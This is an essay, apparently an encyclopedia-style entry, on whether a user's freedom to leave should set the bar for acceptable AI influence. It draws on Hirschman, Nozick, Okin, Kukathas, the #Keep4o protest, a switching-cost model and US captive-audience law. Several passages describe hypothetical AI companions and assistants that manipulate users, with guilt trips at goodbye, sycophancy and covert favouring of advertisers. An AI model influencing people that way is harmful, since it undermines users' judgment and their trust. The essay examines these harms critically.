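# Whether a user's ability to exit should set the bar for acceptable AI influence

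## What being able to leave means, and what it is supposed to show

Freedom to leave, or exit, is one proposed standard for judging AI systems' influence on their users. Assistants such as ChatGPT advise people about money and medicine and argue with them about politics. AI companions, which are chatbots designed for a continuing emotional relationship with the user, may keep someone company for years. Both change what people believe and do, and many think this influence is easier to justify when the user can close the app and go elsewhere. The idea is older than computers, and economists have applied it to shops and schools, and political theorists to marriages, churches and states.

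A man sells funeral insurance outside a railway station. He has a four-minute talk, every statement in it is true, and he gives it to anyone who slows down. The next day he gives the same talk, word for word, in a locked prison day room, where a guard has told the inmates to sit until he finishes. Most people would think worse of the prison visit, though the product is the same and what he says is just as true. The difference is in what the audience's presence shows. People at the station can walk away, so a listener who stays for all four minutes has in some small way chosen to, and a salesman who badgers people will soon lose his audience. The inmates have to stay, so their presence doesn't show that they chose to listen.

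The difference shows less than it seems to. If the policy is worthless and the man lies about it, he cheats the commuter who signs just as he cheats the inmate. If a nurse visits the same day room to explain a hepatitis vaccine, the inmates cannot leave then either, yet few people would object to her talk.

The usual vocabulary comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who asked in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) what people do when an organisation they rely on gets worse. They can leave (exit), or stay and try to change what it does through complaint, protest, voting or formal participation (voice). Loyalty, often listed as a third response, is an attachment that affects the choice between the two, since a loyal customer puts off leaving. Hirschman also thought that easy exit can weaken voice, because the best complainers are often the first to leave. All three appeared in August 2025,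 when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed an older one, GPT-4o, for most users. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts with the protest hashtag #Keep4o. One user wondered about getting used to Gemini, Google's rival assistant. Others demanded the old model back, and some wrote about it as a friend or as family. OpenAI restored it within days.

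### Kinds of influence

Influence is the widest term and covers any way of changing what a person believes, wants or does. An assistant that lists one hotel above another may influence the booking without arguing for either. Persuasion changes beliefs or choices by giving reasons or evidence that the person can assess. For example, an assistant might use interest rates to explain why a user should repay one loan before another. Manipulation goes around a person's judgment or exploits a weakness in it. A companion app manipulates its user if it answers every goodbye with a message about how lonely it will be. Coercion makes the penalty for refusing so heavy that nobody could reasonably expect the person to refuse. An app would be coercing a user if it threatened to publish her intimate messages unless she renewed her subscription.

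El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, make similar distinctions, but they use "persuasion" to include manipulation and call the narrower category "rational persuasion". They concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise but also shames the client about his body.

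A program that tests many messages and keeps whichever ones hold users longest could end up using guilt trips that no employee chose. These would affect a user who is trying to say goodnight in much the same way as deliberate ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes several positions on whether such influence counts as manipulation. Some philosophers reserve the word for intended influence, while others think carelessness about how the influence works is enough.

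The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observed that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation perverts the way she decides. Coercion may remove the option to leave or attach a prohibitive penalty to it, so checking whether people can leave will usually catch it. Manipulation can leave every option in place, including exit, and influence how the person decides whether to leave. How it does so depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers disagree about. If it is essentially hidden influence, its target doesn't see anything she needs to get away from. If it is trickery, she may have false reasons to stay. Nagging and guilt trips fit neither description well, because they work by making it unpleasant to leave, and their target often sees exactly what is going on.

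### What a user might leave

"You can always leave" is ambiguous, because it could mean leaving a conversation, a product, or AI-mediated life as a whole. Ending a conversation takes a second. Giving up a product takes longer, and the user may lose a saved history and habits that took effort to build. Getting away from AI altogether is probably impossible for most people.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that AI already governs people through search engines and social media, because these systems determine much of what people can find out and what choices they have. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) describes a man who shops online for an engagement ring in a private browsing window so that advertisements for rings won't follow him across his devices and spoil the surprise. He can leave any jeweller's site, but he can't easily leave the advertising system, and he has already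 changed his behaviour because of it. Hamilton also discusses banks that use an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. An applicant may never have used a chatbot, and there is no program she can close to avoid the algorithm's decision. Someone who deletes every account still lives in a country whose other voters get their news from algorithmic feeds.

So a person can be free to end any conversation with an AI and still have no way out of other kinds of AI influence. A critic and a company can easily misunderstand each other if they have different kinds in mind. The company can reasonably answer a complaint about a tedious chatbot by saying that the user can close the tab, but this doesn't answer the loan applicant's complaint. The opposite mistake is to think that because nobody can opt out of a society that AI has shaped, a user who dislikes one assistant is stuck with it.

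### When the button works and the exit does not

Political theorists recognize from other settings that people can have a right to leave without being able to use it. Robert S. Taylor's *Exit Left* treats exit as a protection against arbitrary power, and marriage is one of its main cases. Liberal divorce law gives an abused wife a formal right to leave, but intimidation and the risk of poverty may keep her from doing so. Taylor argues that exit fully protects her only if it is legally possible, economically feasible and a loss to the abuser. The last condition matters because a husband or company that loses nothing when someone leaves has no reason to behave better.

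Whether a person can use her exit depends on her own situation. She has to notice the influence, have an alternative, be able to bear the consequences of leaving, and still be able to want to leave. Any of these conditions can fail even if the cancel button works. Effective exit is exit that meets all four.

If an assistant has slightly favoured one pension company for a year, a user who would have cancelled had she known may never consider leaving. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that long exchanges let a system influence a user in steps too small to notice and adjust its approach to her replies. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), another study of the #Keep4o protest, notes that users typically cannot observe the configurations behind an assistant's answers and have to infer changes from the answers themselves. Sometimes they can do this quickly. The protest over GPT-4o began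 within hours, although in that case OpenAI had announced that it was replacing an entire model. A slow tilt on one topic gives users much less evidence.

A user who does notice may have nowhere to go, depending partly on what she would accept as a substitute. Someone who valued GPT-4o for help with drafting could try another assistant, but that would not replace it for someone who thought of it as a particular friend. Lai describes earlier research by Banks on the closure of a companion app called Soulmate. Some users tried to recreate their companion on another service, while others, who had the same rival products available, felt it was bound to the app and mourned it as dead. In *Exit, freedom and gender*, Kukathas (2013) writes that the right to leave a cultural or religious group depends partly on the society a person would be entering. For the user of an AI system, that society is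 the rest of the market. If every assistant on sale is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to affirm what users say whether or not they are right, she cannot escape the flattery by switching.

Leaving can also mean giving up something the user relies on or cares about. About 13% of the posts in Lai's sample mentioned dependence on the model for work or other practical purposes, and about 27% expressed an emotional attachment. One creative professional called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". The posts show what sort of thing people stand to lose, but they came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so the percentages are no guide to how common such ties are among ChatGPT's users in general. Almost any departure involves some loss or effort, and having to enter her preferences again does not by itself trap a user. She is captive if leaving would require more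 of her than others could reasonably ask. No measurement will settle what is reasonable. An hour of retyping surely is, and the loss of a housebound person's only regular company plausibly is not, but many cases lie in between.

The ability to want to leave is the most awkward condition of the four. The user sees the influence, has somewhere to go and is able to move, but she stays because she likes it. Usually this means she is content, but wants can also adapt to circumstances. In Boston Review, a reply to the political theorist Susan Moller Okin describes a woman's right to leave a religious order as crucial but insufficient where girls have grown up unable to scrutinise its practices. On this view, preferences adapted to unjust circumstances do not automatically deserve respect. Similarly, a companion app might wear down its user's interest in other people over a year, and its maker might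 then cite her renewals as proof that she is satisfied.

According to *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), users of AI companions in China disputed accounts that treated their attachment mainly as unhealthy dependency. They called the restrictions on companions "one-size-fits-all" because adults and minors seemed to get much the same treatment, as did casual users and people in long relationships. They also argued that the restrictions could cut people off from emotional support. They did not oppose all rules, and proposed some of their own.

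Their objection has force. Much of the appeal of exit as a standard is that the user judges for herself whether a companion is good for her, by staying or leaving. If an outsider can declare her wish to stay defective, most of that appeal is gone. But if nobody can question that wish, the most successful manipulation, the kind that removes the wish to leave, would pass the test. A partial solution is to ask how the wish to stay came about, rather than whether staying is wise. A provider that produced the wish by guilt or deceit could not cite it in its defence. Someone would still have to find out what produced the wish, which may be very difficult from the outside.

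### Three claims about exit

People who say that exit matters can mean different things by it. The boldest version, the sufficiency claim, is that influence on people is acceptable if they are free to leave. A single case of wrongful influence on someone free to leave would refute it, and the lying salesman at the station seems to be one. A defender can answer that the commuter never noticed the lie and so never had effective exit. This is fair, but if every deception counts as a failure of exit, the claim relies on a rule against deception, and "exit" is only a label for that rule. The answer also fails to cover some cases. Suppose a chatbot persuades a man, with accurate arguments that he fully understands, that he could safely defraud his sister. He could have stopped the conversation at any point, but the influence is wrong because of what happens to his sister, who took no part in it.

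Under the necessity claim, influence is acceptable only if people are free to leave, though other conditions may also apply. One case of acceptable influence on someone who is not free to leave would refute this, and the nurse in the day room is probably such a case. A bedside assistant that explains to an immobile patient why her tablets matter may be another. A defender could limit the claim to influence exercised for profit, which would still rule out the funeral salesman's influence but allow the nurse's. But the claim would then depend on profit as well as captivity, and the defender would have to explain why profit makes the difference.

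The graded claim is more modest: the harder it is to leave, the stricter the rules on influence should be. It can be true even if both of the others are false, and it is compatible with a flat ban on lying to people who could leave at any moment. It is also harder to refute, because it holds only other things being equal, so one counterexample is not enough. A critic would have to find pairs of cases that differ only in the difficulty of leaving and show that the same rules suit both, or argue that this difficulty merely tends to accompany what matters. The prison case is a good test of the second argument. The inmates cannot leave the room, but they also live under a guard who may remember which of them looked bored. If the sales talk is objectionable because of the guard and not because the inmates cannot leave, the strictness of the rules should depend on power.

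The ability to exit is only one proposed test of acceptable influence. On the consent view, acceptability depends on whether the person agreed to this kind of influence with an adequate understanding of it. Defenders of voice ask whether the people being influenced have any real means of changing what the provider does. Others focus on unequal power. Hamilton, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, holds that a person is dominated whenever someone else can interfere in her choices at will and with impunity, even if they never do.

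## The case for judging influence by freedom to leave

Defenders of exit rely on two arguments that are easily confused. The first is that staying is evidence of acceptance. Suppose a woman pays every month for an assistant that plans her family's meals. If she is still renewing after two years, though three rivals cost about the same, she probably thinks the service is good for her on balance, even if an outsider disagrees. The second argument is that the threat of leaving restrains the provider. The company would like to add a sponsor's noodles to every second recipe, but it holds back because it expects customers to notice and leave.

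Either argument can hold where the other fails. If a retired programmer runs a free chatbot as a hobby and doesn't care how many people use it, his users' staying may show that they like it, but the threat of their leaving gives him no reason to behave well. If a customer of the meal planner has never looked at a rival, her renewals show very little, but the threat of customers leaving may still protect her, because pickier customers get the same recipes and would leave if the recipes got worse. That protection lasts only as long as the company treats everyone alike, since software that can predict who will never leave would let it recommend the noodles only to those customers.

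### Worlds that people can walk out of

The purest version of the discipline argument is a thought experiment in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a work of libertarian political philosophy. You imagine any world you like, including the people in it. Each of them can also imagine a world and leave yours to live there, and the people in that world can do the same. Nozick uses "association" for a world that everyone is free to leave and "east-berlin" for one that stops some of its people from leaving. He then asks what an association would have to be like for its members to stay.

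In Nozick's thought experiment, anyone can leave for another world they imagine, so a stable world could not be a tyranny. If you made yourself absolute monarch and exploited everyone else, they would all move to a world that was the same except that you were not in it. The same reasoning applies to two exploiters or to twenty. In general, an association is stable only if no group of its members would do better by seceding and living on their own. Nozick then adds competition between associations, which, like the freedom to leave, protects people without requiring anyone to be kind. If one association offers a newcomer less than her presence is worth to its members, another can gain by offering her slightly more. The bidding continues until she receives roughly what she contributes.

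Nozick knew that in real communities, learning about the alternatives takes effort, moving takes money, and some communities try to keep their members ignorant of what is outside. For the real world he proposed a framework, in effect a minimal state, that protects people's freedom to form, join and leave communities and otherwise lets each community run itself, even in ways a libertarian would hate. Part of his case is that nobody knows enough to design the best community. He lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra, Moses and about thirty other people, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He concludes that people should try out many communities and abandon the ones they find defective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes this as a discovery procedure.

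It seems sensible to let users try several AI assistants and leave the ones they don't like, because nobody knows whether people are better off with a blunt assistant or a gentle one, and the answer probably varies from person to person. But this process selects the assistants people stay with, so its results are only as good as people's reasons for staying. If users are more likely to stay with an assistant that flatters them than with a candid one, the flattering assistants will survive.

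Nozick saw a version of this problem, in which you imagine people who want above all to live in the world you have made for them, "even though in it they are abject slaves". They would never leave, whatever another world offered. He therefore rules out imagining a world so that its inhabitants' wish to live there follows logically from your description, or follows causally in a way you know about. He saw no need to exclude causes unknown to the imaginer: "If he doesn't know about it, he can't exploit it."

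That may be true of someone imagining a world, but a company can profit from guilt trips that its software found by trial and error, without any employee choosing them. For Nozick's rule to work for AI providers, it would have to cover wants produced this way as well as those produced on purpose.

Some of what he says counts against the sufficiency claim. He concedes that "If you don't like it here, don't join" has more force than telling someone to leave a community that has changed since she put down roots there. He adds that friends of liberty never thought that "the existence of America made legitimate the practices of Czarist Russia". His remedy is to let her insist, when she joins, on a contract that promises her compensation if the community departs from an agreed structure, which she can spend on leaving. This may work for a commune with forty members, but someone who subscribes to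 an AI assistant gets standard terms and can't negotiate a clause about what happens if its personality changes.

Another difficulty with using Nozick to show that staying means acceptance is his low standard for a voluntary choice. In one of his examples, twenty-six men and twenty-six women all rank the other sex in the same order. The top pair marry, then the second pair, and so on, until the last man and the last woman can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick holds that they marry voluntarily, because everyone who turned them down had a right to. By the same reasoning, a user stays voluntarily with a bad assistant when every other one is worse, as long as nobody has violated her rights. Perhaps she does, but then we can infer hardly anything from her staying about whether she approves of how the assistant treats her.

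### Spouses, employers, officials and voters

Taylor's *Exit Left* applies the discipline argument to marriages, workplaces and governments. He argues that being able to choose among many possible partners or providers, and to leave unsatisfactory ones, "is the best way to protect participants from arbitrary power". He borrows Adam Smith's example of a tradesman who serves a hundred or a thousand customers and so does not depend entirely on any one of them.

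Taylor borrows an example from Philip Pettit that resembles what some people want from an AI coach. A man who drinks too much gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells the friend to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice. If he begs for the key that evening and the friend refuses, the friend does him no wrong, because the friend is following his instructions. Pettit thinks this shows the importance of voice, since the friend knows what the man wants only because the man said so. Taylor asks what would happen if many people offered to keep keys, at various prices. The man could leave a keeper who was careless or a bully, and explicit instructions would matter much less because keepers would learn what clients wanted by seeing which keepers clients hired and which they left.

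The threat of leaving often works even if nobody leaves. A husband who knows that his wife could leave is more likely to listen to her. Factory owners will restrain an abusive foreman if they expect to lose good workers over him. A city may curb bribery among its officials if businesses can move away and pay their taxes elsewhere. The possibility of exit gives force to complaints, so exit can strengthen voice as well as weaken it. This happens only if leaving is easy enough and would hurt whoever holds power.

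Making exit slightly easier can also hurt the people it should help most. No-fault divorce allowed either spouse to end a marriage by leaving, so a husband could threaten to walk out on a wife who had no income. Taylor's *Republicanism and Markets* cites some evidence that the change especially disadvantaged stay-at-home mothers. Hirschman's worry that the best complainers leave first also applies to AI assistants, which might lose their technically skilled users at the first sign of trouble and keep everyone else.

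Taylor's solution is to make exit much easier, especially for the worst off. He suggests job training, women's shelters, relocation vouchers and a basic income. He prefers these to having officials supervise marriages or workplaces, because the officials would gain discretionary power and some would abuse it. For AI users, the equivalent might be a right to take their saved history to a rival service. Taylor admits the approach has limits. Young children lack the judgment to use exit responsibly, and some dependent elderly people have nowhere else to go, so the state may need to protect both groups directly.

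The legal scholar Ilya Somin favours exit for a different reason, which is that people choose more carefully when they vote with their feet than when they vote in elections. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter has little reason to study tax policy. But a family will get the city it chooses to move to, which gives it good reason to research schools and rents first. If Somin is right, a decision to stay or leave is better evidence of considered judgment than a vote is. Someone choosing an AI assistant for herself would likewise think harder than she would when answering a poll of ten million users about how it should behave.

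The incentive covers only what she can find out and what affects her. She will learn within a day that an assistant is slow, but she may never learn that it favours an advertiser, and she has little reason to look into what it does to other people. *Giving Meaning to Voice and Exit*, Adam Thierer's essay in Cato Unbound, quotes Somin's own view that "No technological innovation provides an adequate substitute" for choosing where to live and work.

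Thierer is interested in exit as bargaining power, and his main example is innovative companies that move, or threaten to move, to places with friendlier rules. He counts it as a gain for freedom when politicians then have to give way, though others will see it as a loss. The argument that exit imposes discipline applies to anyone who depends on someone else staying, whether or not they deserve the pressure. A state that wants to restrain a manipulative companion app may face this pressure itself, because the app's maker can threaten to leave.

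### Letting people judge for themselves

In *The liberal archipelago*, Kukathas (2003) makes freedom of association the fundamental principle of a free society. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2021), a review of the book, explains that the liberal society is the sea and the associations in it are the islands. Each association sets its own rules, and people who don't want to follow them leave or face exclusion. The associations need not be liberal. Freedom of association is valuable even to people with no interest in freedom, because it lets them live by their beliefs whether or not they chose those beliefs freely.

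In an earlier lecture, *Is feminism bad for multiculturalism?*, Kukathas (2001) explains more clearly where an island's authority comes from. He argues that a group's power over its members is legitimate only because they acquiesce in it and always have the right to leave. Acquiescence, he says, need not amount to full voluntary consent or enthusiasm. If members do not reject a practice, the practice has "a certain minimal legitimacy", so outsiders should be wary of suppressing it but may still criticize it. The group gets no special protection. It cannot claim exemption from criminal or contract law, and the state should let it wither if its members drift away.

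Judging AI influence by freedom to leave lets users decide for themselves whether it is good for them. For example, a widower might spend his evenings talking to a companion app. His daughter finds this sad, but he prefers it to how his evenings were before. Under this standard, nobody has to settle which of them is right as long as he can stop.

When people set up a new community, Nozick would forbid even compulsory information programmes and waiting periods meant to correct supposed defects in people's decisions. By that standard, a law requiring a companion app to remind users that it is a machine might be unacceptable. This seems too strict even for someone who cares mainly about exit. A user's decision to stay is better evidence that she accepts the app's influence if she knows it is a machine, so the reminder strengthens the exit argument, and she can still ignore it.

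Some critics deny that freedom to leave could ever be enough. Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004) discusses the philosopher Michael Otsuka, who held that political authority is legitimate if and only if those subject to it have freely given informed consent. According to the post, liberal egalitarians would object that a theocratic republic with an inquisition and a torture chamber would be illegitimate even if its citizens had a practical option of leaving. Kukathas can partly avoid this objection because he claims so little for acquiescence. He can call the republic abominable and still ask whether an outside power trying to reform it would do better.

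### How much harm a free user will put up with

The discipline argument implies that the threat of leaving limits how badly a provider can treat its users. How tight that limit is depends on the users' alternatives. Nozick writes that a person will "swallow the imperfections of a package" when no attainable alternative is worth its extra cost to her, and economists who study switching costs reason in much the same way. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the idea.

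Let v be the value that a user gets from her assistant before counting any harm from its influence, and let m be that harm. The value of her best alternative is o, and c is the cost of leaving. She stays as long as

v − m ≥ o − c,

which is the same as

m ≤ v − o + c.

The right-hand side is the most harm the provider can do without losing her. If v is 30, o is 25 and c is 10, the limit is 15, with 5 coming from the assistant being better than its rival and 10 from the cost of leaving. The discipline argument is strongest when c is zero and the rival is just as good, because the first condition lowers the limit to 5 and the second lowers it to zero.

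Now suppose that she notices only half the harm. She compares 30 − m/2 with 25 − 10, so harm can reach 30 before she leaves. At that point the assistant is worth nothing to her overall, though leaving would have given her 15. Suppose the influence also makes leaving feel worse, perhaps because she has grown attached, so that it feels like a loss of 20 instead of 10. She now stays as long as m/2 ≤ 25, so harm can reach 50. She still sees no reason to leave, even though the assistant does her far more harm than good.

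| Case | Harm she notices | Felt cost of leaving | Most harm before she leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving is free | All | 0 | 5 |
| Leaving has a cost | All | 10 | 15 |
| Half the harm is hidden | Half | 10 | 30 |
| Leaving also feels worse | Half | 20 | 50 |

The two problems compound each other. If k is the share of the harm that she notices, the limit is (v − o + c)/k. Raising the felt cost of leaving from 10 to 20 allows 10 more units of harm if she notices all of it, but 20 more if she notices half. As k approaches zero, the limit grows without bound. The limit also depends on her alternatives. If the rival became manipulative and its value fell from 25 to 10, the limit in the second row would double to 30, even though her own assistant had not changed.

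The model depends on several assumptions:

- Money, time, attachment and damage to a person's judgment all fit on one scale. Nobody knows how to measure them that way.
- The user is right about v and o and makes mistakes only about the harm and, in the last case, possibly about the cost of leaving. In reality she may think too well of a rival and leave a good assistant.
- All the harm falls on her. Harm to her family or to other voters doesn't enter her calculation, so her freedom to leave sets no limit on it.
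- What she values stays the same. If the influence changed her tastes so that she came to value the assistant more, v would rise, and it would be unclear what to count as harm.
- The provider profits from the harm and knows how far it can go. One with scruples, or one that was afraid of journalists or courts, would stop earlier, so the figures are ceilings and not predictions.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) summarises earlier models of switching costs, in which firms first invest in winning customers and then profit from them once they are locked in. A user who chose carefully on her first day may therefore have a worse product by her third year than the one she assessed.

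In their own model, a company selling AI systems decides how much to spend on reducing harm, and a business buying one decides how closely to monitor the results. If switching would be expensive for the buyer, evidence of harm is less useful to it, so it monitors less. The seller then runs less risk of a penalty and spends less on safety. In their worked example, a system with no safety spending would cause harm with probability 0.6. The seller spends enough to lower this to 0.37 when the switching cost is 9, in arbitrary units, and to 0.27 when it is 1. Adding strong independent audits brings the probability to zero.

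This supports the discipline argument, since easier exit leads to less harm. But with the numbers in the example, the audits would bring the probability of harm to zero even if the switching cost were still 9. Burnat and Davidson also prove that strong enough audit rights work at any level of lock-in. The sizes of these effects mean little, because Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers. But the model suggests that exit is one source of discipline among several, and that it works poorly when the customer can't see what the provider is doing.

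### People who cannot imagine leaving

The discussion so far has assumed that the user has an alternative in mind. Susan Moller Okin's objection concerns people who do not. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), she argued that a formal right to leave is often worth much less to women than to men. Girls in some religious and cultural groups get less schooling than their brothers, marry young, and are taught that their place is to serve. Some lack the means to leave, and for others the idea is close to unthinkable. A woman in the second group never compares v − m with o − c, because the alternative, o, does not occur to her.

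Okin concludes from this, as *Multiculturalism and Feminism* summarises, that a liberal society should tolerate a group's discrimination against women only if those women have "realistic rights of exit", meaning they are truly free to leave and build a life elsewhere. This is a version of the necessity claim that requires effective exit.

Okin also criticised Kukathas directly, and he sets out her objections at length. She argues that when outsiders don't intervene in a group, its elite stays in charge. Members may acquiesce because of powerlessness or "socialization into inferior roles", in which case their acquiescence shows how strong the group's hold is but is little evidence that the hold is legitimate. Families also have great scope to coerce daughters in private, where a right to leave is little help.

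He concedes that elites will usually dominate and that many people acquiesce because others have socialised or manipulated them into it. But he denies that giving the state more power is a good remedy, because people who can capture power within a group are also well placed to capture it at higher levels. Even well-meaning governments do terrible damage. For decades, Australian officials took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families and placed them in white foster homes, mostly in the belief that this was good for the children.

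His other reply is that Okin faces a dilemma. If outsiders disregard what women say they want because their upbringing produced it, the women lose the little say they have, so "imputing to them insufficient autonomy is also to deny them autonomy". He agrees that a court should annul the marriage of a bride who married under duress, if she asks. But another bride may have no wish to marry and do so anyway, out of respect for her parents and a deep conviction that it is her duty. She may be worse off than the first because she appears to have made a genuine choice, but it is hard to see what any law could do for her.

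The reply about state power concerns who should intervene, not whether the group treats its members acceptably. Because Kukathas grants that manipulation can produce acquiescence, he can no longer treat acquiescence as good evidence that members are well treated, only as a reason for outsiders to be cautious. An AI company could use that reason to argue against a ban on its product, but not to show that it had treated its users well. His fear of concentrated power does not clearly favour the company either, because he was defending communities against a much larger state, and a provider with hundreds of millions of users is not a small community.

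The dilemma is harder to answer, though it is less acute for most users of AI than for Okin's women. An adult who starts using a companion app at forty remembers living without one and knows people who still do, but a child who has confided in one since she was seven may not. Nozick and Taylor both allow for such cases. Nozick says that children must somehow learn what alternatives exist, even if their home community would prefer that they did not. Taylor wants girls in insular communities to have civic education, as well as the services and income that would let them leave later. Baccarini and Perhat make a similar criticism of Kukathas in *Living According to Conscience*, arguing that a right not to be coerced when leaving is insufficient unless people also have the capability to leave.

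These proposals mostly avoid the dilemma, because they add to what a person knows and can do without overruling her if she decides to stay. They are less help to someone who sees the alternative clearly but cannot bring herself to take it. Kukathas quotes an 1899 letter by Raden Adjeng Kartini, a young Javanese woman who longed to escape the customs of her country and believed she could break with them. But "the love I have for those who gave me life" held her back. Schooling and money would not have weakened that love, and it isn't obvious that anyone should have tried to weaken it.

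## How law and research ethics treat people who cannot leave

Love and upbringing kept Kartini from leaving, and a court could not easily measure either. For decades, American judges and research ethics boards have had to decide what others may do to people in plainer cases, such as commuters, employees and prisoners. Their decisions are useful for testing the three claims about exit because they had disputes to settle and no theory of exit to defend.

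The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what government may do about speech. When a judge in these cases sides with a speaker, the judge holds only that the state may not punish or silence him, and he may still have behaved badly.

### Streetcars, letterboxes and front doors

American lawyers call people a captive audience when they cannot readily avoid speech they don't want to hear. An early U.S. Supreme Court case, *Public Utilities Commission v. Pollak* (1952), concerned Capital Transit, which had a near monopoly on buses and streetcars in Washington, D.C. By October 1949 the company had put radios in 212 vehicles, playing mostly music with about three minutes of advertising an hour. Two passengers argued that this violated their liberty, but in a survey on board, 76.3% of passengers favoured the radio and only 3% firmly opposed it. Justice Felix Frankfurter recused himself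 because he considered himself "a victim of the practice". The Court let the broadcasts continue, holding that people have less privacy on a bus than at home and that one objector could not override the majority.

Justice William Douglas wrote in dissent that everyone on a streetcar had in a sense chosen to ride, but that thousands of people had no other practical way to get to work, and compulsion by circumstances "can be as real as compulsion which comes from a command". Someone who dislikes a programme at home can turn it off, and a diner can walk out of a noisy restaurant, but a passenger can only sit and try not to listen. Douglas feared that whoever controlled the loudspeakers would move on from music to politics. Justice Hugo Black thought the music lawful but would have forbidden news, speeches and propaganda.

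This case counts against the claim that influence is acceptable only if people can leave. The Court allowed the radio even though, if Douglas was right, the passengers could not leave. The ruling doesn't prove that the radio was acceptable. Three minutes of advertisements an hour does seem tolerable to impose on commuters, though an hour of campaign speeches would not be.

In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders refuse sexual advertising by mail. Congress had passed it after complaints about such advertising rose from 50,000 to 250,000 a year. A householder who thought an advertisement sexually provocative could have the Post Office order the sender to stop writing to her and delete her name from its lists. No official checked her judgment, so she could use the law even against a dry goods catalogue. Mail-order companies objected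 that this violated their freedom to communicate, but the Court replied that nobody may force ideas, even good ones, on "an unwilling recipient".

The law gave householders a new exit and let each of them decide whether to use it, without banning any advertisements. Nozick and Kukathas find exit attractive because it leaves this choice to the individual. The law also spared the Post Office from having to decide which advertisements were offensive.

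A year later, in *Cohen v. California* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction of Paul Cohen, whom a California court had sentenced to 30 days in jail because his jacket, which he wore inside a Los Angeles courthouse, read "Fuck the Draft". He won partly because anyone who disliked the jacket could look away. Some of those people were presumably jurors or witnesses who had to be in the building, but the Court considered whether they could avoid seeing the jacket rather than whether they could leave the courthouse.

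The justices later disagreed about whether looking away is enough protection. Harry Lehman, a candidate for the Ohio legislature, wanted to advertise inside the cars of a city-owned transit line that accepted advertisements from cigarette companies, banks and churches, but not from politicians. In *Lehman v. City of Shaker Heights* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the city's refusal by five votes to four. Four justices said that the city was running a business and could reasonably spare its captive riders political advertising. Douglas, who cast the fifth vote, thought a poster in a streetcar was as inescapable as a loudspeaker.

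Justice William Brennan replied for the four dissenters that nobody has to read a poster. He also noted that the city's policy let a company advertise snowmobiles, while people who wanted to restrict snowmobiles because of their noise could not advertise in reply. His point holds for captive audiences generally, because a rule that protects them from controversy may leave them hearing only from people with something to sell.

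The clearest case of captivity is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Frisby v. Schultz* (1988). In 1985, opponents of abortion picketed a doctor's home in Brookfield, Wisconsin, at least six times, for an hour or more each time. The town then banned picketing in front of any home. The Court read the ban as covering only protests aimed at a single house and upheld it, reasoning that a family with pickets outside has "no ready means of avoiding the unwanted speech". Protesters could still march through the neighbourhood, knock on doors and send letters.

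The family could have avoided the protests by going out whenever the protesters came. The Court did not expect them to, which suggests that captivity depends on what can reasonably be asked of someone, not on whether they can physically escape. Brennan agreed that the town could protect the family but thought a complete ban went too far. He would have let the town limit the number of protesters, their hours and their noise, while allowing one silent person to walk up and down with a sign.

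Courts have recognized few captive audiences. *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), a U.S. Supreme Court case, arose after members of the Westboro Baptist Church picketed a Marine's funeral with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". The Marine's father could hardly have skipped the funeral, but the protesters stood about 1,000 feet away, and he saw only the tops of their signs until he watched the news that night. The Court declined to treat him as a captive audience, noting that it had applied the doctrine sparingly.

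One reason to be cautious about restricting speech to protect captive listeners is that nearly everyone is captive somewhere. People can't avoid the streets they live on, the offices they work in or the waiting rooms where they sit, and if captivity justified restrictions in all of these places, little free speech would remain. The other reason is that officials could abuse the power to restrict speech. In Cohen v. California, the Court warned that a government could ban particular words as a pretext for banning unpopular views. A government could just as easily use the protection of unwilling listeners as a pretext.

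### Meetings that employees may not skip

In 2021, workers at an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island began organising a union. According to OnLabor, a labour law blog, Amazon responded by holding anti-union meetings as often as every 45 minutes, six days a week. Managers told workers when to attend, escorted them there and scanned their badges. The workers still voted for the union in April 2022. A captive audience can therefore resist, but the meetings may still have swayed some workers.

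For more than 75 years, employers could lawfully require workers to attend meetings where the employer gave its views on unions. In November 2024 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that oversees union elections, ruled in *Amazon.com Services LLC* that employers may not compel attendance under threat of discipline or dismissal. The agency's summary, *Board Rules Captive-Audience Meetings Unlawful*, gives three reasons: workers have a right to decide whether and how to take part in a debate about a union, the meetings let the employer watch how workers react, and the employer's power to require attendance gives its message a coercive character.

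Employers may still hold the meetings and say everything they said before, but they have to tell workers the subject in advance, make attendance voluntary, punish nobody for staying away and keep no record of who came. Without the last condition, a formal right to leave may protect workers very little, because a worker who walks out while a supervisor is writing down names reveals her opinion of his argument.

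Employers object that the rule restricts their speech. They pay for the working day and can require staff to spend part of it on fire drills or sales targets, so they see no reason to treat unions differently. A 1947 amendment to federal labour law also protects an employer's right to express views about unions, if the employer makes no threats or promises. Supporters of the rule can reply that employers may still make the same arguments and lose only the power to require staff to listen, which a good argument against a union does not seem to need.

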